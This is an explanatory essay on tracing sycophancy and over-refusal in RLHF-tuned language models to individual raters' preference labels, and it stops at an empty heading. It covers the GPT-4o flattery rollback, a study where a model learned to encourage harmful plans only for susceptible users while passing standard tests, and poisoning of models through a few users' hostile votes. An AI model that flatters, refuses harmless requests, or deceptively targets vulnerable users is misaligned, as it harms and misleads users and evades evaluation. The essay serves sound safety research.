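# Tracing a language model's learned behaviors to individual raters in its preference data

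## Preference data, raters, and what a trace has to show

Preference data are records of which of several language model responses a person judged better. Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection, and then tune it to act as an assistant, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model so that the second model gives its responses high scores. Raters are the people who compare or score responses, though much of the literature calls them annotators or labelers.

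Tuned models often show habits that their developers did not want, such as giving in to users who are wrong or refusing harmless requests. Because tuning uses people's judgments, such a habit might come from particular raters. For example, one group of raters may have kept choosing flattering answers, and the model may have learned flattery from their labels. Tracing a behavior to raters means establishing each step between their choices and the model's behavior. No published study appears to have done this all the way from identifiable raters to a deployed model. Existing work covers single steps, and it is easy to mistake a result about one step for a result about the next.

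### One preference pair, from prompt to tuned model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments on responses from many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One response, from the older model Flan-T5-XXL, is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the GPT-4 response. The prompt, the two responses and the label recording the choice make up one preference pair.

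The label doesn't record why the rater preferred a response. The rater may have known that Ramaphosa was the right answer, or may have liked the longer reply or its careful tone. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative, and that all the responses to a prompt can be wrong. In some interfaces, raters also indicate how strongly they prefer one response (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but developers usually reduce this to a win or a loss before training.

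With many such pairs in hand, the developers fit a reward model: a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$\Pr(y_w \text{ is chosen over } y_l) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

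Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If both responses have the same score, the predicted chance of either choice is one half. If the Ramaphosa response scores 1.5 points above the Zuma response, the predicted chance that a rater picks it is about 82%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt would change no prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

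The reward model then stands in for the raters while the developers tune the language model itself. In this role the language model is called the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Tuning looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the same language model before this stage. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to reach high scores, so $\beta$ is one of the main settings that control optimization pressure, meaning how hard tuning pushes toward high-scoring responses.

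Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the expression above satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for each pair that involves the policy alone:

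$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Minimizing this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other response, compared with the reference model. The raters' labels train the policy directly, and the reward is only implicit, as a ratio of probabilities.

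Current systems vary this scheme considerably. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the reasoning model of that name, describes a reward model that reads several responses side by side and predicts a score from 1 to 5 for each. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on an open model from NVIDIA, reports using a generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text, instead of a Bradley-Terry model. The path from label to finished model has also grown longer. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how several developers have replaced the three-step recipe of 2022 (imitate demonstrations, fit a reward model, tune against it) with training a set of specialist models and merging them into one. In Microsoft's case, the raters' labels shape a specialist for helpfulness and safety, and they reach the final model through that specialist's outputs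 and a short last round of tuning on a similar recipe.

### What training does with the rater's identity

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the score $r$ depends on the prompt and the response but not on the rater. As Liu and colleagues explain, this assumes that all raters share one underlying preference mechanism.

That assumption can hide differences between raters. Suppose that, across many similar pairs, 70% of labels favor the flattering response and 30% favor the blunt one. The best-fitting score gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 in favor of flattery. The gap is the same whether every rater picks flattery seven times in ten, or seven raters in ten always pick it and the other three never do. Only the second case has distinct groups of raters to find, and they can't be identified from the fitted reward model because it is the same in both cases.

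*Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes this kind of pooling as standard practice. Developers collect comparisons, fit one reward model to all of them, and optimize against its single score. Where several raters have judged the same pair, developers often also reduce a split vote to one majority label, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes, so the minority's choices on that pair have no effect on training. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists the influences combined in the single score, including the rater's psychology and culture and the interface the rater used. These influences persist in the reward model, but nobody can tell from the model which raters they came from. Finding out requires the labels, each with a rater ID, a code that shows which labels came from the same person.

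### Sycophancy and over-refusal

Sycophancy, one of the two main test cases, is endorsing or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. For example, a user asks which planet is the largest, the model answers Jupiter, the user insists that this is wrong, and the model apologizes and switches to Saturn. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of reversal in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly at first, challenged each answer with 11 objections of varying force, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. Such a test does not measure flattery of the user or their work, which is also sycophancy.

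Over-refusal is declining a harmless request. For example, a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer, and the model declines because it takes "kill" literally. Microsoft AI treats over-refusal as the counterpart of unsafe compliance, which is fulfilling a request the model should have refused, and trains against both.

Raters probably favor sycophancy and needless refusals for different reasons. Lambert says sycophancy reflects issues within people that developers often would not think to cover in the criteria they give raters. Developers do write detailed policies on refusals, so a rater who prefers a needless refusal may be applying the policy as written.

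### Who the raters are

Most raters who produce preference data for the best-known models do it as a job. According to Lambert, developers buy the data from specialized vendors. A smaller contract might cost around half a million dollars and run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and developers often discard much of the early data. The developer and vendor agree on long instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. These instructions are usually not made public, though OpenAI released the ones for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Other raters are crowdworkers, who pick up short tasks through online marketplaces, or experts such as programmers and mathematicians, who judge answers that a layperson could not check.

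Users of a product act as raters too, often without thinking of it as rating. ChatGPT has shown some users two responses and asked which they preferred. Visitors to Arena, a public comparison site, vote between models. Many products offer only a thumbs up or down, which rates a single response instead of comparing two, but some training methods can use such ratings directly. Unlike paid raters, users judge replies to their own questions and opinions, which matters for sycophancy. Lambert says that, for this reason, it is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should be allowed to label the responses, and he credits the question to the researcher John Schulman.

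The rater is increasingly an AI model. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, while a label from a model costs less than one cent. He says AI feedback eventually became the default, but frontier developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Lambert writes in the textbook that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and says in the lecture that no study has mapped it across all domains. Disclosures for individual models vary. Microsoft AI trained its reward model only on human preference data, bought from several vendors, but combined that model's scores with those of AI judges and automatic checks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on another NVIDIA model, lists a mixture of HelpSteer3 (a dataset with human labels), Arena votes and synthetic safety data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025),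 people verified a small seed set of pairs and language models extended the labeling to a much larger pool. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the Allen Institute for AI's open model of the same name, describes its preference data as high-contrast pairs. According to Blank and colleagues, no person chose the winners in the main sets for the 7-billion-parameter version. In 125,000 pairs, a large model's response counted as preferred over a small model's by rule, and GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000.

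### Four claims that need different evidence

When somebody says that a model's sycophancy "comes from the raters", the statement can mean any of four things, in rising order of strength:

1. Some raters favor the behavior in their labels.
2. Those raters' labels moved the reward model toward the behavior.
3. Those raters' labels changed the behavior of the tuned model.
4. Those raters are answerable for the behavior.

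Claim 1 is about people's choices, so one can examine it without training a model. This requires labels with rater IDs and enough mixed pairs, in which one response shows the behavior and the other does not. The comparison must also account for differences in prompts, because a rater who happened to receive unusual prompts will look unusual. Finally, the pattern has to be stable enough to count as a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this last condition often fails. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding opinions. In one classic study, respondents who faced the same political questions months apart often answered almost at random. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters in their analysis of two feedback datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A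 lopsided record from one rater may therefore reflect carelessness more than preference.

Evidence for claim 2 has to come from the reward model. It should show whether the score gap between, say, flattering and blunt responses shrinks when the developers fit the model without the rater's labels, or with less weight on them. A rater can strongly prefer flattery without affecting that gap much, either because they labeled too few pairs or because everyone else chose the same way on those pairs. DPO has no separate reward model, so the same question applies to its implicit reward.

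Testing claim 3 requires removing or relabeling the suspected data, retraining the tuned model, and checking whether its behavior changes more than it does after removing an equal amount of data at random. Showing that the labels changed the reward model is not enough, because something the reward model learned from raters could be visible in its scores and still never reach the policy. In an audit at Microsoft AI, 87.8% of the responses that violated safety policy still got 3 or more from the reward model. The developers therefore gave the minimum reward to every response that a safety judge marked as a violation, whatever the reward model's score.

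Preference tuning can also change a behavior with no human rater involved. Blank and colleagues found that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although the preference pairs contained no overt example of a model caving in to a user. When they trained only on the pairs labeled by rule, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs, it was 0.6%, which is strong evidence that the direction of the labels mattered. But the rule simply preferred the response from the larger of two models, which was also by far the more sycophantic. Seen on its own, the rise from 12% to 32% could easily be mistaken for the effect of sycophantic raters.

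Claim 4 is a judgment about responsibility, and no training experiment can settle it. It requires support for the first three claims as well as facts about the work: what instructions the raters received, what they could know about how their labels would be used, and who decided to pool those labels and train on them. These facts are mostly unavailable. Lambert lists as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values, and says that outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model reflects the specification its raters received. If a rater preferred a needless refusal because the instructions called for caution, the first three claims could all be true of that rater, but the person to question would still be whoever wrote the instructions.

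## How a minority of raters can tilt a model

Raters who prefer flattery can change how a tuned model behaves even when most other raters don't share their preference. Tuning responds to the difference in score between flattering and blunt responses, and when the other raters are almost evenly split, a small group can decide which kind scores higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives most of this mechanism mathematically and tests part of it on public reward models. Its theory treats the raters as one population, so applying it to a minority takes an extra step.

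### From a gap in scores to a change in behavior

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think the answer is yes. A response can agree with the user or correct them, and in this setting sycophancy means agreeing. Write $t = 1/\beta$ for the tilt strength, so that a larger $t$ means more optimization pressure. The policy that maximizes the tuning objective from the previous section is then

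$$\pi_t(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\, r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{t r}$ over the reference model's responses. Tuning multiplies each response's original probability by a weight that grows with its score. Let $A$ be 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. The tuned model's rate of agreement is the reference average of $A e^{tr}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the original rate gives

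$$\Pr_t(A=1) - \Pr_{\mathrm{ref}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(A,\, e^{t r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance result is that agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses carry larger weights, on average, than correcting ones. The derivation isn't specific to sycophancy, so the result applies equally to refusals of harmless requests.

Equivalently, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ is the average weight of the agreeing responses and $m_0$ that of the correcting ones. If both kinds had the same distribution of scores, the ratio would be 1 and no amount of tuning would change the rate. In this idealized picture, tuning amplifies a tilt that is already in the reward. The final rate also depends on how often the model agreed before tuning. If it agreed once in a thousand responses, multiplying the odds by ten would bring the rate to only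 about 1%.

When the tilt strength $t$ is low, the direction of the change depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of correcting ones. When $t$ is high, a few very high scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the best 1% score 3. The mean gap favors agreement, and with $t=1$, a model that used to agree 30% of the time agrees 49% of the time. With $t=5$, it agrees only 0.2% of the time, because the top 1% of corrections now receive nearly all the probability.

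### From labels to the gap in scores

Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic to connect the gap to the raters. For each prompt, it averages the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ over the mixed pairs, where $p$ is the probability that a rater drawn from the pool prefers the agreeing response. Under Bradley-Terry these log-odds equal the score difference, so the statistic equals the mean reward gap if the model describes the pool's choices correctly and has unlimited data.

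Averaging log-odds can favor a different response than counting wins does. Suppose the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where it endorses something absurd. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction. An auditor who only counted how often raters chose the agreeing response would wrongly conclude that the reward favors agreement.

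The assumption that Bradley-Terry fits the pool is strong, because a mixture of people with different preferences usually violates it even if each person satisfies it. Shapira and colleagues therefore prove a weaker version. If all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, each percentage point of average error in the fitted model reduces the gap that the statistic guarantees by about 0.11. So a pool that leans only slightly toward agreement may yield no guarantee.

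Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the rater's identity as "hidden context" because a reward model trained on pooled preferences never receives it. They prove that when raters disagree, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to be compared. A Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out.

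In an invented example, 60% of raters rank a blunt response first, a flattering one second and an evasive one last. The other 40% rank the flattering response first, the evasive one second and the blunt one last. The blunt response beats each rival 60% of the time. The flattering response beats the blunt one 40% of the time and, because the majority ranks it second, always beats the evasive one. Its average win rate is therefore 70%, which gives the minority's favorite the highest score.

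The majority could reverse this by pretending to prefer the evasive response to the flattering one, which would cut the flattering response's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Even if a rater's labels are consistent, then, a trace may not reveal what the rater actually prefers.

### Measurements on public reward models

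Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions with a user's belief or objection added. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 responses that took the user's side and 64 that stuck to the facts. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

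Three reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, gave the agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rates were similar across the models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The models therefore scored corrections higher on most prompts, and the overall effect of tuning on sycophancy would depend on which prompts one counts and how large the score gaps are.

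Those figures only roughly measure the preference for agreement itself. The researchers produced one set of responses with instructions to be supportive and the other with instructions to be accurate, and did not control for length or tone, so some of the gap could come from a preference for an encouraging style. At least one prompt also contains no real error, since the user just asks for the model's favorite color and guesses blue. The reward models are also small compared with commercial systems.

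The second experiment tested whether the sign of the gap predicts behavior. The researchers split the prompts by that sign and applied best-of-$N$ selection, sampling $N$ responses from a model and keeping the highest-scoring one. As $N$ grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favored agreement and less sycophantic where it favored correction. The same model was also more sycophantic after tuning with reinforcement learning than before.

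The best-of-$N$ result is partly expected, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses. It still shows that a gap measured on responses written to instructions carries over to responses that a different model produces without those instructions. But the study has no rater IDs and does not compare reward models trained with and without particular labels. Its experiments test how reward affects behavior, and it relies on the theorems to connect labels to reward.

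### A worked example with one rater in five

In a hypothetical example, a fifth of the raters choose the agreeing response in 90% of mixed pairs, and the rest choose it in 45%. All raters label the same number of pairs, and responses of the same type, agreeing or correcting, have the same score.

The pool as a whole chooses agreement $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.45 = 54\%$ of the time, which gives log-odds of +0.16. Without the fifth, the figure is 45% and the log-odds are −0.20. These are also the score gaps, because with only two distinct scores the Bradley-Terry model fits the pool exactly. Tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{t \times \text{gap}}$. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, the tuned model's rates are:

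| Tilt strength $t$ | All raters | Without the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tuning) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | 26% |
| 5 | 49% | 14% |
| 10 | 68% | 5% |

The labels are the same in every row. At a tilt strength of 5, the model agrees with a mistaken user about half the time if the fifth is included and about one time in seven if it is left out. At a tilt strength of 1, including the fifth hardly matters. Best-of-$N$ selection would have a larger effect because it uses only the order of the scores. Keeping the best of four responses gives 76% agreement with a mistaken user when the fifth is included and under 1% when it is left out, however small the gap between the scores. Real scores overlap, which reduces this effect.

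The result also depends on the other raters. If the fifth's choices and $t=5$ stay the same, but the others choose agreement 30% of the time instead of 45%, the tuned model agrees 8% of the time when the fifth's data is included and 0.6% when it is removed. Tuning therefore reduces sycophancy either way. If the others choose agreement 60% of the time, the rates are 92% and 76%, so the model is very sycophantic even without the fifth's data.

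Removing the fifth lowers the rate from 49% by 35 points, but no fixed share of the behavior can be attributed to the group or to anyone in it. If only half of the group is removed, the remaining pool chooses agreement exactly 50% of the time, the gap is zero, and the tuned model stays at 30%, a drop of 19 points. Removing the other half instead has the same effect. The two separate drops add up to 38 points, but removing both halves together lowers the rate by 35. At a tilt strength of 10, the corresponding figures are 76 and 63. A trace can show how much the rate changes when this group's labels are left out, given these other raters and this training setup.

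### How few people can matter

In the example, the pool splits evenly when about 11% of raters belong to the agreeing group. Near that point, one more rater can change the sign of the gap, but this need not change the model's behavior much. If the pool goes from 50% to 50.1% agreement, a model tuned at strength 5 goes from 30% to about 30.4%.

Leaderboards built from real votes show the same sensitivity. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top model in a Bradley-Terry ranking. On data from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough to swap two versions of GPT-4 at the top. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to one ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions with expert judges, the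 researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes. These are worst cases, because the method searches for the votes whose removal would most affect the result. They also concern rankings of models rather than reward models that score text, so they aren't evidence that two labels can make a chatbot sycophantic.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad. Their proof concerns a method designed for raters with diverse preferences, in which a rater can exaggerate how much they care about a feature that matters to nobody. In ordinary pooling, a rater who only picks winners has less room to exaggerate but can still report a mild preference as if it were absolute.

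Experiments on user feedback suggest that the number of hostile examples a person contributes often matters more than their share of the whole dataset. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a single user who can only write prompts and vote on the responses can change a model for everyone. The effect became statistically significant at about 100 hostile examples, and in one test it remained strong when those examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The paper's explanation is that ordinary feedback concerns other things and so doesn't counteract the hostile examples.

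That explanation fits the theory, in which only mixed pairs change the gap. If 2% of raters happened to label 20% of the mixed pairs, they would have as much influence as the fifth of raters in the worked example.

But the size of the effect depended heavily on the test. In one experiment on invented facts, a tenth of the data was hostile, and the model's rate of choosing the false answer to multiple-choice questions rose from 5% to as much as 65%. When the model wrote freely, its answers about invented facts and false news changed only with far more hostile data. With 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, 16% of outputs were affected. Insecure programming habits spread more easily, reaching 60% of open-ended solutions. The experiments used open-weight models, and a company that filters or limits votes by account could get different results.

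A very small group of raters can also change a model's behavior without shifting the average. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tuned a model on feedback from simulated users who talked about their problems as if to a therapist. Only 2% of these users rewarded the model for endorsing harmful plans. The model learned to recognize them from what it was told about them and to encourage their plans, while it behaved properly with the rest. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

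In the theory above, each prompt has its own score gap. If susceptible users write recognizable prompts, they are the only raters on those prompts, so the other 98% of users can't outvote them. A trace that measures only the model's average behavior would miss the effect. Language models generated both the users and their votes in this study, so it shows that a model can learn such targeting but doesn't measure how often real users produce it.

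Williams and colleagues note that a model generally has no information about which paid rater will judge a response, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average. That protection weakens when raters converse with the model themselves. Shapira and colleagues likewise conjecture that sycophancy is worse when raters write their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known commercial case involved feedback from ordinary users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback and reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

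OpenAI's longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. The company believed these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said user feedback can favor agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

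This adds a factor missing from the one-fifth example, the weight the developer gives each source of reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores agreement 0.5 points below correction and the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 points above. With weights of 70% and 30%, the combined gap is −0.11 and tuning reduces agreement. With equal weights, the gap is +0.15 and tuning increases agreement, even though the users' votes are the same.

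OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Offline evaluations looked good, and none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in trials seemed to like it. The trials measured success partly through thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so a bias toward agreeable answers could both shape the model's training and help it pass the trials.

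The case is suggestive but incomplete evidence for a trace. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and the rollback removed all the changes at once, so it cannot show how much the thumbs signal contributed. The company published no results from training the same update without that signal. It also did not say how many users had supplied the ratings, or whether a few accounts supplied many of them. It was clearer about responsibility, writing of user feedback that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Users who gave a rating were reacting to one answer and had no say in how much weight their rating would get.

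## Checking whether the records allow a trace

In the GPT-4o case, outsiders can't tell which users favored flattery, because they have no record of who gave which rating. Public preference datasets have milder versions of the same problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that an analyst can usually expect to find the prompts, responses and labels, and often the timestamps. Rater IDs are unreliable, and detailed logs of who received which task are often missing. Some of these gaps can't be repaired later, so an auditor should check the records before estimating anything.

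### Rater IDs and the number of labels

Without rater IDs, it is impossible to tell whether a taste is shared by the whole pool or held by a few people. The IDs can be random codes, as long as each person keeps the same code across batches and no two people share one.

Rater IDs help little when each person supplied only a few labels. In PRISM, the median rater made 19 comparisons, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). That paper introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, where the median is 67. If one pair in ten is mixed, the median rater has about two mixed pairs in PRISM and seven in Community Alignment. For a rater who chooses flattery about half the time, seven mixed pairs give a 95% margin of error of roughly 37 percentage points. With 100 mixed pairs, the margin is about 10 points.

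Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, came from a much more concentrated workforce. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data when the researchers screened their workforce. The researchers judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not on their labels. If the 80% share held for all of the roughly 160,000 comparisons in the paper, those workers averaged about 6,500 each. If one pair in ten were mixed, the margin of error for a rater with that many comparisons would be about 4 points.

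When a few raters supply a large share of the labels, a trace is easier, and each of those raters can have more influence on the model. But the public version of HH-RLHF doesn't show which labels came from the same rater, so outsiders can't calculate any rater's tendencies.

It also helps if each rater judges some pairs twice, a few weeks apart. Ghafouri and colleagues' warning about unstable answers applies here, because without repeats a rater with a mild preference can look the same as one who often answers at random.

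### Several raters on the same item

The cleanest way to compare raters is to have them judge the same pairs of responses to the same prompts. If one rater repeatedly picks the flattering response where nine others pick the blunt one, the items can't explain the difference. If the raters saw different items, any difference in their choices could be due to the items.

Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. MultiPref, described in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), has 10,461 pairs labeled by a total of 227 raters. Each pair has four labels, two from experts and two from regular raters.

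Overlap is only useful if the dataset keeps the dissenting labels. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which at least three people scored each response from 0 to 4. When their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the response, and the researchers kept the three sets of scores that agreed most. The vendor also removed scores from people who consistently disagreed with others. Filtering removed about half of all annotations. The successor dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), also keeps the three closest judgments, and it drops the item if even those differ too much.

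These steps make the training data more consistent. In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.791 in the final dataset, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both filtering and clearer guidelines contributed to the rise. But the discarded labels matter for a trace. If only one rater liked flattery, filtering would remove that rater's labels from the items that showed the preference and keep them on the items where others agreed.

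An auditor needs the discarded labels because they are evidence of what a rater favors. The auditor also needs a record of which labels the developers discarded, because those labels had no effect on training.

### How items reached the raters

Suppose all raters have identical tastes. On mixed pairs, they choose the flattering response 70% of the time when a user shares a poem and 20% of the time when a user asks a factual question. One rater labels 90 poems and 10 factual questions and chooses flattery 65% of the time. Another labels 10 poems and 90 factual questions and chooses it 25% of the time. The first rater looks far more sycophantic only because the two were assigned different items.

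This is confounding: a third factor, here the topic, differs between the raters and also affects their choices. In this example an auditor can correct for it by comparing the two raters on poems alone and on factual questions alone. The correction fails when the raters have no topic in common. Write the log-odds that rater $i$ picks the flattering response on topic $k$ as

$$\ln\frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}} = a_i + b_k$$

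where $a_i$ is the rater's tendency and $b_k$ is the effect of the topic. If one rater only ever sees poems and no one else does, the labels determine the sum $a_i + b_k$ and nothing more. Adding one to the rater's tendency and subtracting one from the topic effect leaves every prediction unchanged, so more labels of the same kind don't help.

A third rater who works on both topics can allow a comparison of the other two, but only if that rater's tendency is the same on both. In a large dataset, the auditor should check whether chains of shared topics or items connect all the raters. If the raters fall into separate blocks, no statistical method can compare raters across blocks without further assumptions.

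Random assignment avoids most of this, but raters often have some choice in what they work on. Bai and colleagues collected part of their data by red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful responses. Because the material could be upsetting, they frequently invited workers to switch to the helpfulness task, and those who stayed may differ from those who left. Wang and colleagues told raters to skip anything with personally identifiable information, a sensible rule that still leaves raters to judge what to skip.

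Conversations with several turns add a subtler form of self-selection. In HH-RLHF, the rater continues the conversation from the response they picked, so someone who picks flattery in the first turn has a more flattering conversation to judge in the second. In PRISM, the later responses all come from the model whose first response the rater preferred. Two raters who started with the same prompt could soon be comparing quite different responses, so it is safer to compare raters on first turns.

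### Who wrote the prompt

HH-RLHF and PRISM raters wrote their own prompts. This makes the conversations more natural, but it also makes a rater's taste almost impossible to separate from the task. If one rater asks for comments on their short stories and another asks about tax law, their preferences between responses aren't enough to tell how either would have judged the other's conversations.

Models can also learn to recognize who wrote a text. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three language-understanding datasets written by crowdworkers. Models performed better when given the worker's ID as input, and they could identify the most productive workers from their examples. They often did worse on examples from workers whose writing was not in the training set. The study predates chatbots trained with RLHF, and its workers wrote examples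 rather than comparing responses. But when raters write their own prompts, a reward model could learn to associate a prolific rater's writing style with that rater's preferences. It might then apply those preferences to users who write similarly.

Whether a rater wrote the prompt matters particularly for sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a rater might favor a response that endorses a false belief. The rater may find the response more supportive, even while knowing the belief is false, or may share the belief and think the response is right, which they call self-agreement. Someone who writes a prompt stating a sincere but mistaken belief necessarily holds that belief, whereas another rater may not. This is the basis for the conjecture, mentioned earlier, that what Shapira and colleagues call author-coupled labeling, in which raters judge responses to their own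 prompts, makes both the reward model and the policy more sycophantic. They do not test this conjecture.

As a hypothetical example of how large the effect could be, suppose raters who hold a false belief choose the agreeing response in 80% of mixed pairs, other raters choose it in 40%, and a quarter of the pool holds the belief. Authors who believe what they wrote then choose agreement 80% of the time, while independent raters choose it $0.25 \times 80 + 0.75 \times 40 = 50\%$ of the time. The corresponding Bradley-Terry score gaps are 1.39 and 0. At a tilt strength of 1, a model that agreed with 30% of mistaken users before tuning would agree with 63% after training on the authors' labels, but would stay at 30% with independent labels.

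A direct test would have the author and several randomly chosen raters judge the same mixed pairs. In a separate session, the researchers would ask everyone, including the author, what they believe about the question, since people sometimes write prompts that don't reflect their own views. Two comparisons would then separate the explanations:

- Among raters who did not write the prompt, do those who share the mistake choose agreement more often than those who don't? That would be evidence of self-agreement.
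- Do authors choose agreement more often than other raters who share the mistake? That would suggest that people like being agreed with, over and above thinking the response is correct.

The researchers could then train two reward models on the same pairs, one with the authors' labels and the other with an equal number of labels from independent raters. If the conjecture is right, the first model should favor agreeing responses more than the second does. Tuning a policy against each reward model would test the rest of the prediction.

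Among existing datasets, Community Alignment comes closest to allowing such a test. Its raters judged responses to prompts the researchers supplied and to prompts they wrote themselves, and the dataset has rater IDs. An analyst could check whether the same person favors agreement more often in conversations they started. But the prompts differ in topic as well as authorship, so a difference would only be suggestive. Comparing HH-RLHF with HelpSteer2, where over 95% of prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, would give weaker evidence, because the two datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and models.

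### Time, instructions and the source of the responses

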